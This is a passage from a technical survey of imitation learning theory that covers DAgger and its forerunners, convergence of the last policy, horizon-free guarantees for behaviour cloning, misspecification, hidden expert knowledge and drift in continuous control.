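The regret $\gamma_N$ shrinks roughly as $1/N$. After on the order of $\mu T$ rounds, ignoring logarithms, it contributes at most a constant, and the remaining term is $\mu T \varepsilon_N$.

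This result requires three conditions. The first is that the loss is *strongly convex* in the policy's parameters, which means that it curves upwards at least as steeply as some quadratic bowl. Each new round's loss is then a smaller share of the accumulated loss, so it moves the lowest point less. Fitting a linear policy by squared error, with a penalty on large weights, satisfies this condition. Training a neural network doesn't, so for most current systems the theorem motivates DAgger but doesn't guarantee that it will work, although it often works well.

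The class of policies must also contain one that has a low error in hindsight. That policy has to agree with the expert on the states from every round, including the strange ones that the first bad policies reached. The expert's own policy meets this requirement if the class contains it. Otherwise the best policy's error in hindsight, $\varepsilon_N$, may be large, and low regret then means only that the learner did about as well as a policy that often disagrees with the expert.

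Finally, the guarantee applies to *some* policy in the sequence, or to one picked from it at random, but not to the last one in particular. This is why step 6 includes testing.

The number of rounds in the theorem is also very pessimistic. For a one-minute drive with $\mu = 5$, it is on the order of $\mu T = 3{,}000$, assuming unlimited driving in every round. With a fixed number of rollouts per round, it rises to the order of $\mu^2T^2$. In the experiments below, 20 rounds were plenty.

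### Forerunners, and a version that counts costs

Earlier methods also trained on the learner's own states, but they were awkward to use. In 2010, Ross and Bagnell proposed *forward training*, which fits a separate policy for each time step. The policy for step 1 trains first, the policy for step 2 trains on the states the first one leads to, and so on. Each policy therefore trains on the states it will meet, which removes the covariate shift. But at ten decisions per second, a one-minute drive needs 600 policies, and the system is unusable until the last one is trained.

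SEARN came from language processing, where a program may have to label each word of a sentence as a noun, a verb and so on, using its earlier labels as clues. The method, described in *Search-based Structured Prediction* (Daumé III, Langford and Marcu, 2009), starts with a policy that looks up the correct labels in the training data. In each round, the current policy labels the training sentences. At every word, SEARN tries each possible label, uses the current policy to finish the sentence, and measures how bad the result is. It trains a classifier on these measurements, then forms a new policy that picks at random, at each word, between the classifier and the old policy. Over many rounds, the original lookup policy is used less and less.

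SEARN's guarantee requires the policy to change extremely slowly. According to *Unsupervised Search-based Structured Prediction* (2009), it holds with a mixing probability of $1/T^3$ and at most $2T^3 \ln T$ rounds. For a 20-word sentence, that is a probability of 1 in 8,000 and up to about 48,000 rounds. In practice, people use much larger mixing probabilities.

SMILe (Stochastic Mixing Iterative Learning), also from Ross and Bagnell's 2010 work, applies the same gradual replacement to imitation. It begins with the expert in control. In round $n$ it trains a new policy to imitate the expert on the current mixture's states, then gives that policy a share $\alpha(1-\alpha)^{n-1}$ of the decisions. At the end it removes the expert and scales up the remaining shares. These shares explain a weakness that Ross and colleagues mention, namely that some policies in the mixture are worse than others.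 With $\alpha = 0.1$ and 20 rounds, the first policy, which is plain behaviour cloning because it trained only on the expert's states, makes about 11% of the final decisions, while the latest makes about 1.5%. DAgger seems much better because it keeps the old data but discards the old policies.

One weakness of DAgger is that it counts all disagreements with the expert equally. *Reinforcement and Imitation Learning via Interactive No-Regret Learning* (Ross and Bagnell, 2014) gives the example of a car that drives straight off a cliff. From then on the expert would simply go straight ahead, which is easy to imitate, so on a 1,000-step drive the car might disagree with the expert only once. Its error rate on its own states would then be 0.1%, the same as that of the car that spends at most five steps on the grass.

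Their remedy, AggreVaTe (Aggregate Values to Imitate), trains on costs instead of correct actions. The learner drives up to a random moment and tries some action, then the expert takes over and finishes the run. The total cost from then on becomes one training example. As in DAgger, the examples from all rounds accumulate, and each new policy learns to choose actions with a low expected cost. This estimates the harm in the performance difference lemma directly, so the guarantee no longer multiplies an error rate by $\mu$. Cheng and Boots (2018), in *Convergence of Value Aggregation for Imitation Learning*, add that the learner can beat the expert if its policy class contains policies better than the expert on the states it visits.

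Information about costs takes a lot of driving to collect. In the basic version, a whole run with the expert driving yields one example, whereas DAgger gets a label for every step. Someone also has to be able to measure the cost and let the car try a bad action near a real cliff. In theory, SEARN differs by letting the current policy finish each run, but its users usually approximate this by assuming that the expert finishes, as AggreVaTe does.

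Letting the expert finish can also mislead the learner. Ross and Bagnell describe two roads to the same place, a short one between cliffs and a longer, safe one. The expert can drive the short road, but no policy in the learner's class can, though some could manage the long one. AggreVaTe would still train the learner to take the short road, because the cost from there is low if the expert drives, but in use the expert never takes over. The performance difference lemma remains correct, but every policy that takes the short road makes serious errors on it, and training never measures how well the learner itself would drive the long one.

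### The 2011 experiments

Ross and colleagues tested DAgger on two video games and on handwriting. The first game was *Super Tux Kart*, a racing game, played on a track that floats in space, so the kart can fall off at any point. A human player supplied the steering labels. The learner was the same kind of linear policy as in Bagnell's racing example and chose a steering value five times a second from a 25-by-19-pixel version of the screen. Each round added about 1,000 labelled images from one lap.

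As in Bagnell's example, more laps from the human player didn't improve behaviour cloning, because the laps were nearly all alike. With SMILe the kart still fell about twice a lap after 20 rounds, while with DAgger it almost never fell after five rounds and didn't fall at all after 15. The class of policies and the amount of data were the same, so the difference must come from which states the data covered. The task also suited the method, because the game put the kart back in the middle of the track after a fall, which made recovery easy.

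In *Super Mario Bros.*, Mario runs through a stage of obstacles, gaps and enemies. The expert was a planning program that could read the game's internal state and simulate the future exactly. The learner received only features of the recent images, along with Mario's condition and last six actions, and chose five times a second which of four buttons to press. Its score was the average distance Mario covered before he died, ran out of time or finished the stage, which was about 4,250 units long.

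The cloned Mario often got stuck against an obstacle. The planner always jumped well before it reached one, so the recordings never showed Mario right in front of an obstacle, and the policy hadn't learned to jump from there. More recordings didn't help, for the same reason as with the kart. DAgger's learner also got stuck at first, but the planner then labelled those states with the actions that would get Mario past the obstacle. The best version of DAgger's learner covered about 3,030 units.

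That version halved $\beta$ each round. Dropping it to 0 after the first round gave 2,980, which is hardly worse. Ross and colleagues suspect that the early learners got Mario stuck at one spot, which filled the dataset with copies of that situation, and that occasional actions by the planner freed him to collect more varied data. Learning was clearly slower when $\beta$ fell by only a tenth each round, and the policy was still improving when the experiment ended. DAgger also beat SMILe and every setting of SEARN that they tried. The SEARN setting that replaced the whole policy each round was unstable, which is some evidence for keeping the old data.

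The Mario player trained with DAgger still covered only about 70% of an average stage. Part of the shortfall may come from limits on what the learner could see or represent, which labels on the states it visits can't remove. Its expert, for example, used information that never appeared on the screen.

The handwriting task used about 6,600 words, which the program read one letter at a time from left to right. A classifier that looked at each letter separately got 82% of the characters right. Adding the previous letter as an input raised this to 83.6% when the classifier trained with the *correct* previous letter, though in use it had only its own guess. DAgger trained it on its own guesses, mistakes included, and reached 85.5%. The modest gain makes sense, because a wrong guess affects only one of the inputs to the next decision, and the classifier still has the image of the next letter as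 input. The version of SEARN that was unstable on Mario did about as well as DAgger here.

These three tests were small and used linear models, and the correct answers were easy to get. They are better evidence for the explanation of drift than for how well DAgger would do on a hard problem.

### Is the last policy any good?

Testing every policy in the sequence takes a lot of extra driving, so people often keep only the last one, which has trained on the most data and often does well. Cheng and Boots showed that it can also be the worst policy in the sequence.

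Their example has only two steps. The system starts at position 0. The learner picks a number $x$, which moves the system to position $\lambda x$. It then has to pick the *same* number again, and it pays the squared distance between that number and its position. Always picking 0 costs nothing, so a perfect policy is available. The expert picks whatever number equals the current position, so when the learner arrives at $\lambda x$, the expert's correction is $\lambda x$. Retraining on all the corrections so far sets the next $x$ to their average. Starting from $x = 1$, the learner does this:

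| Policy | $x$ if $\lambda = 10$ | Cost | $x$ if $\lambda = 0.5$ | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 81 | 1 | 0.25 |
| 2 | 10 | 8,100 | 0.5 | 0.06 |
| 3 | 55 | 245,025 | 0.375 | 0.04 |
| 4 | 220 | 3,920,400 | 0.3125 | 0.02 |

With $\lambda = 10$, the first policy ends up at position 10 and the expert's correction is 10. When the learner follows it, it ends up at 100. Each correction was right for the position where the expert gave it, but following it moved the learner somewhere else. This doesn't contradict the 2011 theorem. No single number is close to 10, 100 and 550 at once, so even the best policy in hindsight is terrible, and low regret against it doesn't make the learner's policy good. The hindsight condition is demanding because the learner's class can contain a perfect policy for the *task*, as it does here, without containing one that can imitate the *expert* wherever the learner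 goes.

In general, $\lambda$ is a ratio. The numerator measures how strongly a change in the policy changes the training problem through the states the policy reaches, and the denominator measures how sharply the loss curves. Cheng and Boots proved that if $\lambda$ is below 1, the policies converge, and the last policy's excess loss shrinks at least as fast as $N^{-2(1-\lambda)}$. Reducing this bound tenfold takes ten times as many rounds for $\lambda = 0.5$, but 100,000 times as many for $\lambda = 0.9$, which is impractical. If $\lambda$ is above 1, the policies diverge on some problems, as in the table.

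They also analysed two remedies. The first is to let the expert keep making a fixed share of the decisions, but this is impractical on long tasks. With $\lambda = 2$ and 600 steps, their condition requires the expert to choose over 99.8% of the actions. The second is to add a penalty that keeps the learner close to the expert, for instance by giving extra weight to ordinary demonstrations. This increases the curvature of the loss and so reduces $\lambda$, but it somewhat weakens the guarantee. It is also easy to do, since most projects start with demonstrations.

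Lee, Laskey and colleagues (2019), in *Dynamic Regret Convergence Analysis and an Adaptive Regularization Algorithm*, conclude that ordinary regret is the wrong yardstick. It compares the learner with one fixed policy on the average of all past states, many of which may no longer matter. They use *dynamic regret*, which compares each policy with the best possible policy for the states that it reaches itself:

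$$\sum_{i=1}^{N} \ell_i(\pi_i) - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \min_{\pi} \ell_i(\pi)$$

Dynamic regret differs from ordinary regret only in that the minimum is inside the sum. A car could have low ordinary regret because it follows lanes well, which is most of driving, while being bad at avoiding collisions. Low dynamic regret means the car does nearly as well as its class of policies allows in the situations it is currently getting into.

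No method can guarantee low dynamic regret if the losses change arbitrarily. In imitation, however, they change only because the policy does, and $\lambda$ limits by how much. Lee and colleagues show that if $\lambda$ is below 1, DAgger's average dynamic regret tends to zero and exactly one policy is the best response to its own states. This only partly answers Cheng and Boots, because it requires the same condition on $\lambda$ as theirs, and because a policy that is the best response to its own states can still have a higher overall loss than one that reaches easier states.

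The new measure did lead to a practical method, in which Lee and colleagues adjust the strength of the penalty during training to keep the process stable. In simulations of pole balancing and walking, this reduced both the dynamic regret and the "chattering", in which successive policies jump back and forth. Too strong a penalty makes the policy fit the expert's labels less well, so stability has to be balanced against fit, and $\lambda$ depends partly on the physics of the system, which engineers may not know in advance. Testing every policy and keeping the best, as Ross and colleagues originally advised, doesn't require knowing $\lambda$. In the diverging example, it would have returned the first policy, with a cost of 81 instead of nearly four million.

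## When are demonstrations alone enough?

The quadratic bound makes behaviour cloning look suitable only for short tasks. Foster and colleagues make the strongest case that this is too pessimistic. Their guarantee for cloning doesn't mention the horizon at all, but it has three conditions. The learner has to minimise the log loss, $-\ln \pi(a \mid s)$, summed over all the recorded steps. The expert has to be deterministic. And the problem has to be *realisable*, which means that the class of policies the learner chooses from, $\Pi$, contains the expert's own policy. If the total cost of a run always lies between 0 and $R$, then with probability at least $1-\delta$ a policy cloned from $n$ demonstrations satisfies

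$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + \frac{8R \ln(2|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $|\Pi|$ is the number of policies in the class. For infinite classes, such as neural networks, other measures of complexity replace the count.

Suppose a run has a loss of 1 if it fails and 0 if it succeeds, so that $R = 1$. With 1,000 policies and $\delta = 0.05$, the logarithm is $\ln 40{,}000 \approx 10.6$ and the bound is about $85/n$. About 850 demonstrations therefore bring the gap down to 0.1, whether a run lasts 100 steps or 10,000. A class of a million policies would need about 1,400.

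If every step can cost 1, then $R = T$ and the bound grows linearly with the horizon. This is still much better than quadratic growth, and people used to associate it only with interactive methods like DAgger.

### One disagreement anywhere in a run

The proof counts runs instead of steps. Let $\rho$ be the probability that the learner and the expert disagree *at least once* in a whole run. The argument then has four steps:

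1. The probability of a rollout is a product, so its logarithm is a sum. The terms for the road and the physics are the same for every policy, which means that the policy with the lowest log loss is the one that makes the recorded rollouts, as wholes, most probable. Standard theory then limits how far the learner's distribution over rollouts can be from the expert's. The squared *Hellinger distance*, a measure of the difference between two distributions, is at most $2\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)/n$, which doesn't contain $T$.
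2. If the expert is deterministic, $\rho$ is at most four times that squared distance.
3. $\rho$ is the same whichever policy drives. Start both policies in the same state with the same luck. They do exactly the same things until they first disagree, so either both runs reach a disagreement or neither does.
4. As in the proof of the quadratic bound, only runs with a disagreement can cost more, here by at most $R$ each. The gap is therefore at most $R\rho$.

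The third step avoids the covariate shift. The error rate *per step* depends heavily on who drives. The car that never returns from the grass disagreed with the driver on 0.1% of the driver's steps but on 37% of its own. But the chance of at least one disagreement in a 1,000-step drive is 63% whichever one drives.

If all the policies in the class are deterministic, a simpler argument shows that fewer demonstrations are enough. A policy that disagrees with the expert at some step in 10% of runs has a chance of $0.9^{100}$, or about 0.003%, of matching every step of 100 demonstrations. Even if there are 999 such policies, the chance that any of them matches all 100 demonstrations is under 3%. So 100 demonstrations are enough here. The proof that also covers stochastic policies requires another 750.

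This simpler argument requires the learner to match the recordings perfectly. Foster and colleagues show that if a learner minimizes the number of disagreements but stops slightly short of the minimum, the factor of $T$ can reappear in its guarantee. With log loss, a small shortfall in training adds only a small amount to the gap, and that amount does not grow with the horizon.

### What happened to the quadratic bound?

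Ross and Bagnell's bound, $T^2\varepsilon$, where $\varepsilon$ is the error rate on the expert's states, still holds. Problems arise when someone combines it with an estimate of how small $\varepsilon$ becomes after training on $n$ demonstrations.

Suppose the data guarantees that at most 1% of 1,000-step runs contain a disagreement. Then the per-step error rate $\varepsilon$ could be as high as 1%, if the learner is wrong at every step of those runs, or as low as 0.001%, if it is wrong once in each. The older analysis multiplies the 1% by $T = 1{,}000$ to bound the share of runs that contain an error, which gives a bound of 1,000%. This bound is so loose because it combines two assumptions that no single policy can satisfy: the 1% assumes errors at every step of the affected runs, while multiplying by $T$ is accurate only if each of those runs has one error.

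The same point applies to the lane example, which held $\varepsilon$ at 0.1% for drives of every length. A policy with that error rate disagrees with the driver in about 10% of 100-step drives but 63% of 1,000-step drives, so a handful of long recordings would reveal its errors. With a fixed number of demonstrations, longer runs therefore tend to lower the error rate per step.

An expert who answers questions can't improve on this in general, according to Foster and colleagues. They prove that for any learning method, with or without interaction, there is a realisable problem on which the expected gap is at least a constant times $T/n$, even though the recovery cost is only 1. For example, suppose that one drive in $n$ takes place entirely in fog, and the learner doesn't know which of two actions is right in fog. There is a 37% chance that $n$ drives include no fog, whether they are recordings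 of the expert or practice drives with the expert in the passenger seat. A learner that then guesses wrong will be wrong for all $T$ steps of every foggy drive, so it averages $T/n$ mistakes per drive.

### Walking, shooting and closing brackets

Foster and colleagues tested the prediction by cloning neural-network experts at several horizons. Each learner had the same architecture as its expert but started from new random weights, which made the problem realisable. They scaled the rewards so that the expert's average total was at most 1 at every horizon.

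In Walker2d, a simulated figure learns to walk by moving its joints, and in Beamrider, an Atari game, the player shoots at enemies. As the horizon grew from 50 to 500 steps, the gap between the learner and the expert hardly changed in Walker2d and shrank slightly in Beamrider. Foster and colleagues suspect this is because longer demonstrations contain more data. Walker2d is a slightly imperfect test because the guarantee for deterministic experts doesn't extend to its continuous actions.

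The results were different for Dyck, a language task in which a small transformer must close a series of round, square and curly brackets in the right order. With the number of demonstrations fixed, the gap grew with the horizon. This is consistent with the theory, because longer strings are harder and the learner needs a richer class of policies to represent the expert. As a proxy for this complexity, Foster and colleagues used the logarithm of the product of the sizes of the expert's weight matrices, which rose with the horizon. In a simple game of steering a car around obstacles, both the proxy and the gap rose only a little.

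The explanation is plausible, though the evidence for it is indirect. It also shows how much the "horizon-free" result depends on $\ln|\Pi|$. Walking for 500 steps takes no more skill than walking for 50, but many long tasks are also harder, and for those "horizon-free" is a bit misleading.

Someone who has only recordings may still be able to judge a policy by its log loss on held-out demonstrations. In Walker2d, policies with lower log loss earned higher rewards when run. Squared error was a less reliable guide, since some policies with nearly the same squared error earned quite different rewards.

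### Where the guarantee weakens

Rajaraman and colleagues proved that the gap can be as large as $|\mathcal{S}|T^2/N$ with $N$ demonstrations. This is consistent with a linear bound because their policies may use a different rule at every time step. With $|\mathcal{A}|$ actions, there are then $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|T}$ deterministic policies, so $\ln|\Pi|$ contains a factor of $T$. If policies must use the same rule at every time step, there are only $|\mathcal{A}|^{|\mathcal{S}|}$ of them and $\ln|\Pi|$ no longer grows with $T$. Nearly all practical systems share parameters across steps in this way.

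Interaction is more useful when the steps don't share parameters. Foster and colleagues show that a log-loss version of DAgger then replaces $R$ in the bound with the recovery cost $\mu$, apart from constants and logarithms. For a one-minute drive with $R = 600$ and $\mu = 5$, this makes the bound 120 times smaller. With shared parameters, the same analysis gives DAgger a bound of $\mu T \ln|\Pi|/n$, which for this drive is five times worse than cloning's. These are both upper bounds, so the comparison doesn't mean that DAgger would do worse in practice.

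Knowing the environment can also help with separate rules. Rajaraman and colleagues describe a method for learners that know exactly how actions change the state. The method copies a deterministic expert in states that the recordings cover. In the other states, it chooses actions that bring the overall pattern of visits close to the expert's. This lowers the growth from $T^2$ to at most $T^{3/2}$.

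Experts that vary their behaviour are harder to copy. For these, Foster and colleagues' bound has the form

$$C(\pi) - C(\pi_E) \lesssim \sqrt{\frac{\sigma^2 \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}} + \frac{R \ln n \,\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{n}$$

where $\lesssim$ leaves out constants. The quantity $\sigma^2$ measures how much the expert's random choices affect the outcome, and it never exceeds $R^2$. A driver who passes a tree on the left or the right at random, with equally good results, has $\sigma^2 = 0$, and the slow first term vanishes. If the choices matter, a gap one tenth the size takes 100 times as many demonstrations. When every step can cost 1, the number of demonstrations needed for a given gap can grow as $T^2$, and in the worst case asking the expert doesn't prevent this. But if no single action changes the outcome by much, for better or worse, the growth is linear again.

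Foster and colleagues also construct three problems in which interaction wins by a wide margin, for reasons that have little to do with the horizon:

- *Representation.* The expert's first action follows a complicated random pattern, but the second action can put right whatever the first one did. Cloning has to learn the pattern. DAgger can get the first action wrong and learn the simple correction.
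- *Value feedback.* The expert's behaviour is complicated, but the costs of the actions are simple. A learner that sees these costs in the states it visits, as in AggreVaTe, quickly finds a good action. Adding the same information to recorded demonstrations doesn't help.
- *Exploration.* The expert's answer in one particular state would give away its whole policy, but the expert never goes there. A learner that deliberately visits this state and asks is finished almost at once. Neither cloning nor DAgger benefits, because DAgger doesn't explore on purpose.

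They admit the constructions are somewhat contrived, but the first one resembles a familiar situation. A learner often doesn't need to copy an expert's style if it can get back to a position from which the rest is easy.

### Counting labels instead of demonstrations

Foster and colleagues measure data by the number of whole runs. For someone who pays a human to label camera images, the number of labelled states may matter more. *Interactive and Hybrid Imitation Learning* repeats the comparison by counting labelled states and reaches a different conclusion.

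Its method, STAGGER, is a version of DAgger that asks for one label per run. In each round, the current policy drives, the method picks one state at random from the rollout, the expert labels it, and the policy is updated immediately. At the end, STAGGER keeps all the policies and picks one at random for each new run. For a realisable, deterministic expert and $N$ labels, the guarantee is

$$C(\pi) \le C(\pi_E) + \frac{\mu T \left( \ln|\Pi| + 2\ln(1/\delta) \right)}{N}$$

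Cloning needs $T$ labelled states for each demonstration, so its bound in these units is on the order of $RT\ln|\Pi|/N$. If labelling a state on request takes $k$ times as much effort as recording one step of a demonstration, STAGGER has the better guarantee when $k$ is well below $R/\mu$. For the one-minute drive, $R/\mu$ is 120.

This doesn't contradict the lower bound. In the fog example, the learner gets as much information from one label in a foggy drive as from all 600, so STAGGER needs about as many runs as cloning does but far fewer labels. With 1,000 deterministic policies, $\delta = 0.05$ and a target of at most 60 extra steps outside the lane, its bound gives about 650 labels. Cloning needs 100 demonstrations by the simpler argument above, or 60,000 recorded steps. But those 650 labels come from 650 separate drives by a half-trained car, and the analysis doesn't count the driving.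 That may be fair with a simulator, but on a real road 100 minutes of ordinary human driving might well be easier to collect.

On several of four simulated 1,000-step walking and running tasks, STAGGER matched or beat cloning with half as many labels. The advantage was greater on the harder tasks, and on one of them, Walker, it might have been worth paying about three times as much per label. That saving is real, but much smaller than one might expect from a ratio like $R/\mu$. The theory doesn't cover these tasks, because their actions are continuous.

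Most projects already have some demonstrations. WARM-STAGGER uses them to discard every policy that disagrees with a recording and then runs STAGGER on the rest. Its guarantee is roughly the better of the two separate guarantees:

$$C(\pi) - C(\pi_E) \lesssim \min\left( \frac{R \ln(\tilde{B}/\delta)}{N_{\text{demos}}},\; \frac{\mu T \ln(B'/\delta)}{N_{\text{labels}}} \right)$$

$B'$ is the number of policies not ruled out by the recordings, which can be far smaller than $|\Pi|$. $\tilde{B}$ is the corresponding number when each time step can use a different policy from the class. It can be as large as $|\Pi|^T$, so the first term may be $T$ times worse than the guarantee for cloning alone. The paper conjectures that a better proof would remove this factor.

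An example with a cliff shows why combining recordings with on-policy queries can beat using either alone. The expert drives along the edge of a cliff, where any wrong action is fatal, and is occasionally pushed onto a safe slope. A wrong action on the slope leads to a rest area, which the expert never visits, and a learner that hasn't learned the way out stays there until the run ends. Cloning can learn the edge from recordings but never sees the rest area, so it has to learn the right action in every state on the slope to be sure of avoiding it. STAGGER starts untrained and keeps falling off the cliff before it can learn much. WARM-STAGGER learns the edge from recordings, then enters the rest area by mistake and queries the expert to learn the way out.

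In a simulation with 200 edge states and 1,000 slope states, WARM-STAGGER needed far fewer labels than either alternative when it started with 800 recorded steps. With only 200 recorded steps, it first had to use labels on request to finish learning the edge. On the walking and running tasks, which lack this structure, WARM-STAGGER mostly did about as well as STAGGER when both kinds of label cost the same. When labels on request cost twice as much, a suitable mix of the two kinds was more cost-effective.

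### When the learner can't copy the expert

All these guarantees assume that the learner can in principle copy the expert perfectly. *Efficient Imitation under Misspecification* (Espinosa-Dice, Choudhury and colleagues, 2025) lists reasons why this assumption often fails in robotics. A self-driving car may not recognise a hand gesture at a junction, and a humanoid robot can't move exactly like a person. Even two robots of the same model differ after wear and tear. The problem is then *misspecified*, meaning that the expert's policy isn't in the learner's policy class, and more data can't remove the resulting error.

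Spencer and colleagues distinguish three regimes, assuming unlimited data. Here $\varepsilon$ is the lowest error rate the learner can reach on the expert's states, and $K$ is the largest factor by which any state is more common in the learner's runs than in the expert's.

| Regime | Can the learner copy the expert? | Does the expert visit the learner's states? | Bound on cloning's extra cost | What is needed for growth linear in $T$ |
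|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | yes | doesn't matter | 0 | demonstrations |
| "Goldilocks" | no | yes, at least occasionally | the smaller of $K\mu T\varepsilon$ and $T^2\varepsilon$ | demonstrations; a simulator helps to remove $K$ |
| Hard | no | no | $T^2\varepsilon$ | an expert to ask |

One example is a drone that learns to fly through a forest. In the middle regime, the recordings contain some recoveries, but the learner lacks the capacity to copy everything, so it has to choose where to be accurate. A simulator can show which states the drone will reach. In the hard regime, the drone ends up in places where no recording shows what to do.

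Spencer and colleagues suspect that the middle regime is common in practice. They may be right, but a finite $K$ guarantees little. If a driver is outside the lane 0.1% of the time and a car running the cloned policy is outside it 37% of the time, $K$ is at least 370. With $\mu = 5$ and $\varepsilon$ = 0.1%, the first expression for a 1,000-step drive is then at least 1,850 steps, more than the length of the drive.

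Log loss also loses its special status under misspecification. Rohatgi, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier*, study how much worse the learned policy can be than the best one available. Let $d(\pi)$ be the squared Hellinger distance between the rollouts of policy $\pi$ and those of the expert. With plenty of data, a learning method guarantees

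$$d(\text{learned policy}) \lesssim A \cdot \min_{\pi \in \Pi} d(\pi)$$

and the question is how large the factor $A$ has to be.

For cloning with log loss, $A$ can be infinite. Suppose a driver sounds the horn in one drive in a thousand, and the learner can choose between a policy that copies everything except the horn and one that presses buttons at random. The first policy is nearly perfect, but it gives the horn a probability of zero. If the recordings contain even one honk, the first policy's log loss is infinite and cloning selects the random one. Rohatgi and colleagues show that keeping all the probabilities well away from zero keeps $A$ finite, but it still grows in proportion to $T$. If the best available policy has $d = 0.0001$, it can lose at most 0.01 of the achievable reward. With $A = 1{,}000$, the learned policy has $d = 0.1$ and may lose about 0.3.

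They then show that the demonstrations contain the necessary information but the method fails to use it. A technique from statistics, the *ρ-estimator*, keeps $A$ constant using recorded demonstrations alone. It compares each policy with every rival on whole rollouts and caps the influence of any single rollout, so one odd action can't rule out a good policy. However, it requires a nested optimisation that is impractical for large models. Any method that trains on a sum of separate losses for each step has an $A$ that grows at least in proportion to $T$ on some problem. This includes forward training, even though it uses the learner's own states. In the problem used to prove this, however, the best policy's error is exponentially small. They also show that, under a standard cryptographic assumption, no efficient algorithm can keep $A$ constant for a simple class of next-token models.

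Espinosa-Dice and colleagues, by contrast, hold that a misspecified learner fundamentally needs to interact with the environment, because it cannot avoid every mistake and can learn only through practice which mistakes are serious. The two results are compatible because they concern different degrees of misspecification. The ρ-estimator gives a useful guarantee only if some available policy matches the expert over nearly the whole of most runs. A humanoid robot that always moves a little differently from a person may have no such policy, and $d$ is then large for every policy in its class, including those that do the job well. A similar problem arises in Spencer and colleagues' hard regime. A policy that errs on only 0.1% of steps can still differ from the expert in 63% of long runs, and a bound that is a constant multiple of 63% gives no useful guarantee.

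### When the expert knows more than the learner

Sometimes the learner can't copy the expert because the expert sees something the learner doesn't. This is the case in which Spencer and colleagues accept the causal description of cloning's failures. In *Shaking the foundations*, Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021) illustrate the problem with two boxes, one containing a prize and the other a frog. The expert knows which is which and always opens the box with the prize.

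A model trained on recordings of this expert learns that each box is opened half the time and that the opened box always contains the prize. When the model has to act, it picks a box at random, say the left one, and then predicts with certainty that the prize is inside, because that was true in every recording. In reality, it has a 50% chance of finding a frog. Ortega and colleagues call this a *self-delusion*, because the model treats its own guess as evidence about the world.

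More data doesn't help, since the model already predicts the recordings as well as anyone could without seeing into the boxes. Foster and colleagues' guarantee doesn't apply either, because it assumes that the same action in the same visible state has the same consequences whoever takes it. Here, opening the left box always wins when the expert does it but only half the time when the model does.

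In longer tasks, the model could work out the hidden fact, $c$, from what happens after its actions. After actions $a_1, a_2, \ldots$ with results $o_1, o_2, \ldots$, the correct belief is

$$p(c \mid \text{history}) \propto p(c) \prod_i P(o_i \mid c, a_i)$$

whereas a model that takes its own actions for the expert's uses

$$p(c \mid \text{history}) \propto p(c) \prod_i \pi_E(a_i \mid c)\, P(o_i \mid c, a_i)$$

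The extra factor, $\pi_E(a_i \mid c)$, is the probability that the expert would take that action. It should be included only if the expert, rather than the model, took the action.

Ortega and colleagues show the effect with five slot machines. The best one pays out 75% of the time and the others 25%. The expert knows the best machine and picks it 60% of the time, and each of the others 10% of the time. Suppose the deluded model tries machine 3 and wins nothing. The loss should divide the odds that machine 3 is the best, compared with any other machine, by three. But the expert is six times as likely to pick a machine if it is the best, so the extra factor multiplies those odds by six. Together, the two updates double the odds for machine 3 even though it lost. In one sample run, the deluded model played machine 3 in 19 of 20 rounds, although it paid out only five times and wasn't the best.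 In all three sample runs without the extra factor, the model tried several machines and by the end mostly played the best one.

Whether a model gets stuck depends on whether losses on a wrong machine outweigh the false evidence. In this example, the feedback would have to be right slightly more than 90% of the time, instead of 75%, for the losses to outweigh it on average. *Sequence Model Imitation Learning with Unobserved Contexts* reports sharp thresholds in a similar problem. A small change in the expert's error rate or in the reliability of the feedback took the off-policy learner from matching the expert to repeating its first random choice for 2,000 steps. The on-policy learner matched the expert whenever the feedback carried any information.

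The paper also proves bounds on the average cost per step over a very long run. The bound for on-policy methods depends only on the errors that remain late in the run, after the learner has had time to work out the hidden fact. The bound for off-policy methods adds up all the errors from the start, and on some problems early mistakes do keep raising the learner's cost until the end.

Two simulated running tasks gave similar results. The expert knew the target speed, while the learner either saw only whether it was running too fast or too slow, or had to wait 200 steps to learn the target. Giving the learner the last five steps of history made the cloned policies worse, even though it should have helped them infer the target speed. Policies trained with DAgger showed no such sharp decline.

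Recordings can't easily supply what is missing. Once the learner takes an action that differs from the recorded one, the rest of the recording no longer fits. Ortega and colleagues point out that another recording that begins with the learner's action is no substitute, because the hidden fact may have been different in that run. Their remedy, *counterfactual teaching*, needs an expert who knows the hidden fact and is available during training. The model predicts the expert's action and takes its own, and then the expert reveals what it would have done. Because the model's own actions carry no information about the hidden fact, it learns to judge them only by their results. The procedure is much like DAgger's, but it corrects a bias that remains however large the model and the dataset are, whereas DAgger's advantage shrinks as the learner gets better at predicting the expert.

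Language models face the same problem, because people write with knowledge and intentions that the text doesn't fully reveal. Ortega and colleagues imagine a fast-food assistant that says cheeseburgers are on the menu, accepts the customer's correction that the menu has tacos instead, and then says cheeseburgers again when asked. A model that treats its own earlier sentence as if a well-informed person wrote it is more likely to repeat it. Ortega and colleagues expect the effect to be small when the prompt or the surroundings reveal most of what the expert knew, as they do in many tasks.

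## Why is drift worse in continuous control, and how do robots learn to recover?

Like Ross and Bagnell's quadratic bound, Foster and colleagues' horizon-free guarantee is of little use when actions are real numbers, such as a robot's joint angles and speeds. Its proof relies on runs in which the learner and the expert never disagree, but a learner with finite data nearly always differs slightly from the expert. *The Pitfalls of Imitation Learning when Actions are Continuous* (Simchowitz, Pfrommer and Jadbabaie, 2025) shows this for an easy problem, in which the learner sees the exact height of a curve at $n$ random points and the curve's slope never exceeds 1. The learner can reduce its average error to about $1/n$, but in the worst case it never gets a new height exactly right.

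Rounding every action to the nearest degree would make exact agreement possible, but it adds a small error at each step. Drift therefore depends on whether small errors fade or grow.

### Reacting the wrong way

A *stable* system is one in which the effects of small disturbances die out. Simchowitz and colleagues use a strong version of this property. Take any two runs, one with states $s_t$ and actions $a_t$, the other with states $s'_t$ and actions $a'_t$. Then

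$$\|s_{t+1} - s'_{t+1}\| \le c\,r^{t}\,\|s_1 - s'_1\| + \sum_{k=1}^{t} c\,r^{t-k}\,\|a_k - a'_k\|$$

for some constants $c \ge 1$ and $r < 1$. With $c = 1$ and $r = 0.9$, a displacement of 1 cm shrinks to 0.35 cm in ten steps. Even if the robot makes an error of the same size at every step, the errors together never displace it by more than ten times that size. If the system remains stable with the *learner* in control, the learner's extra cost is at most a constant times its total error on the expert's states, and the constant doesn't depend on the length of the run.

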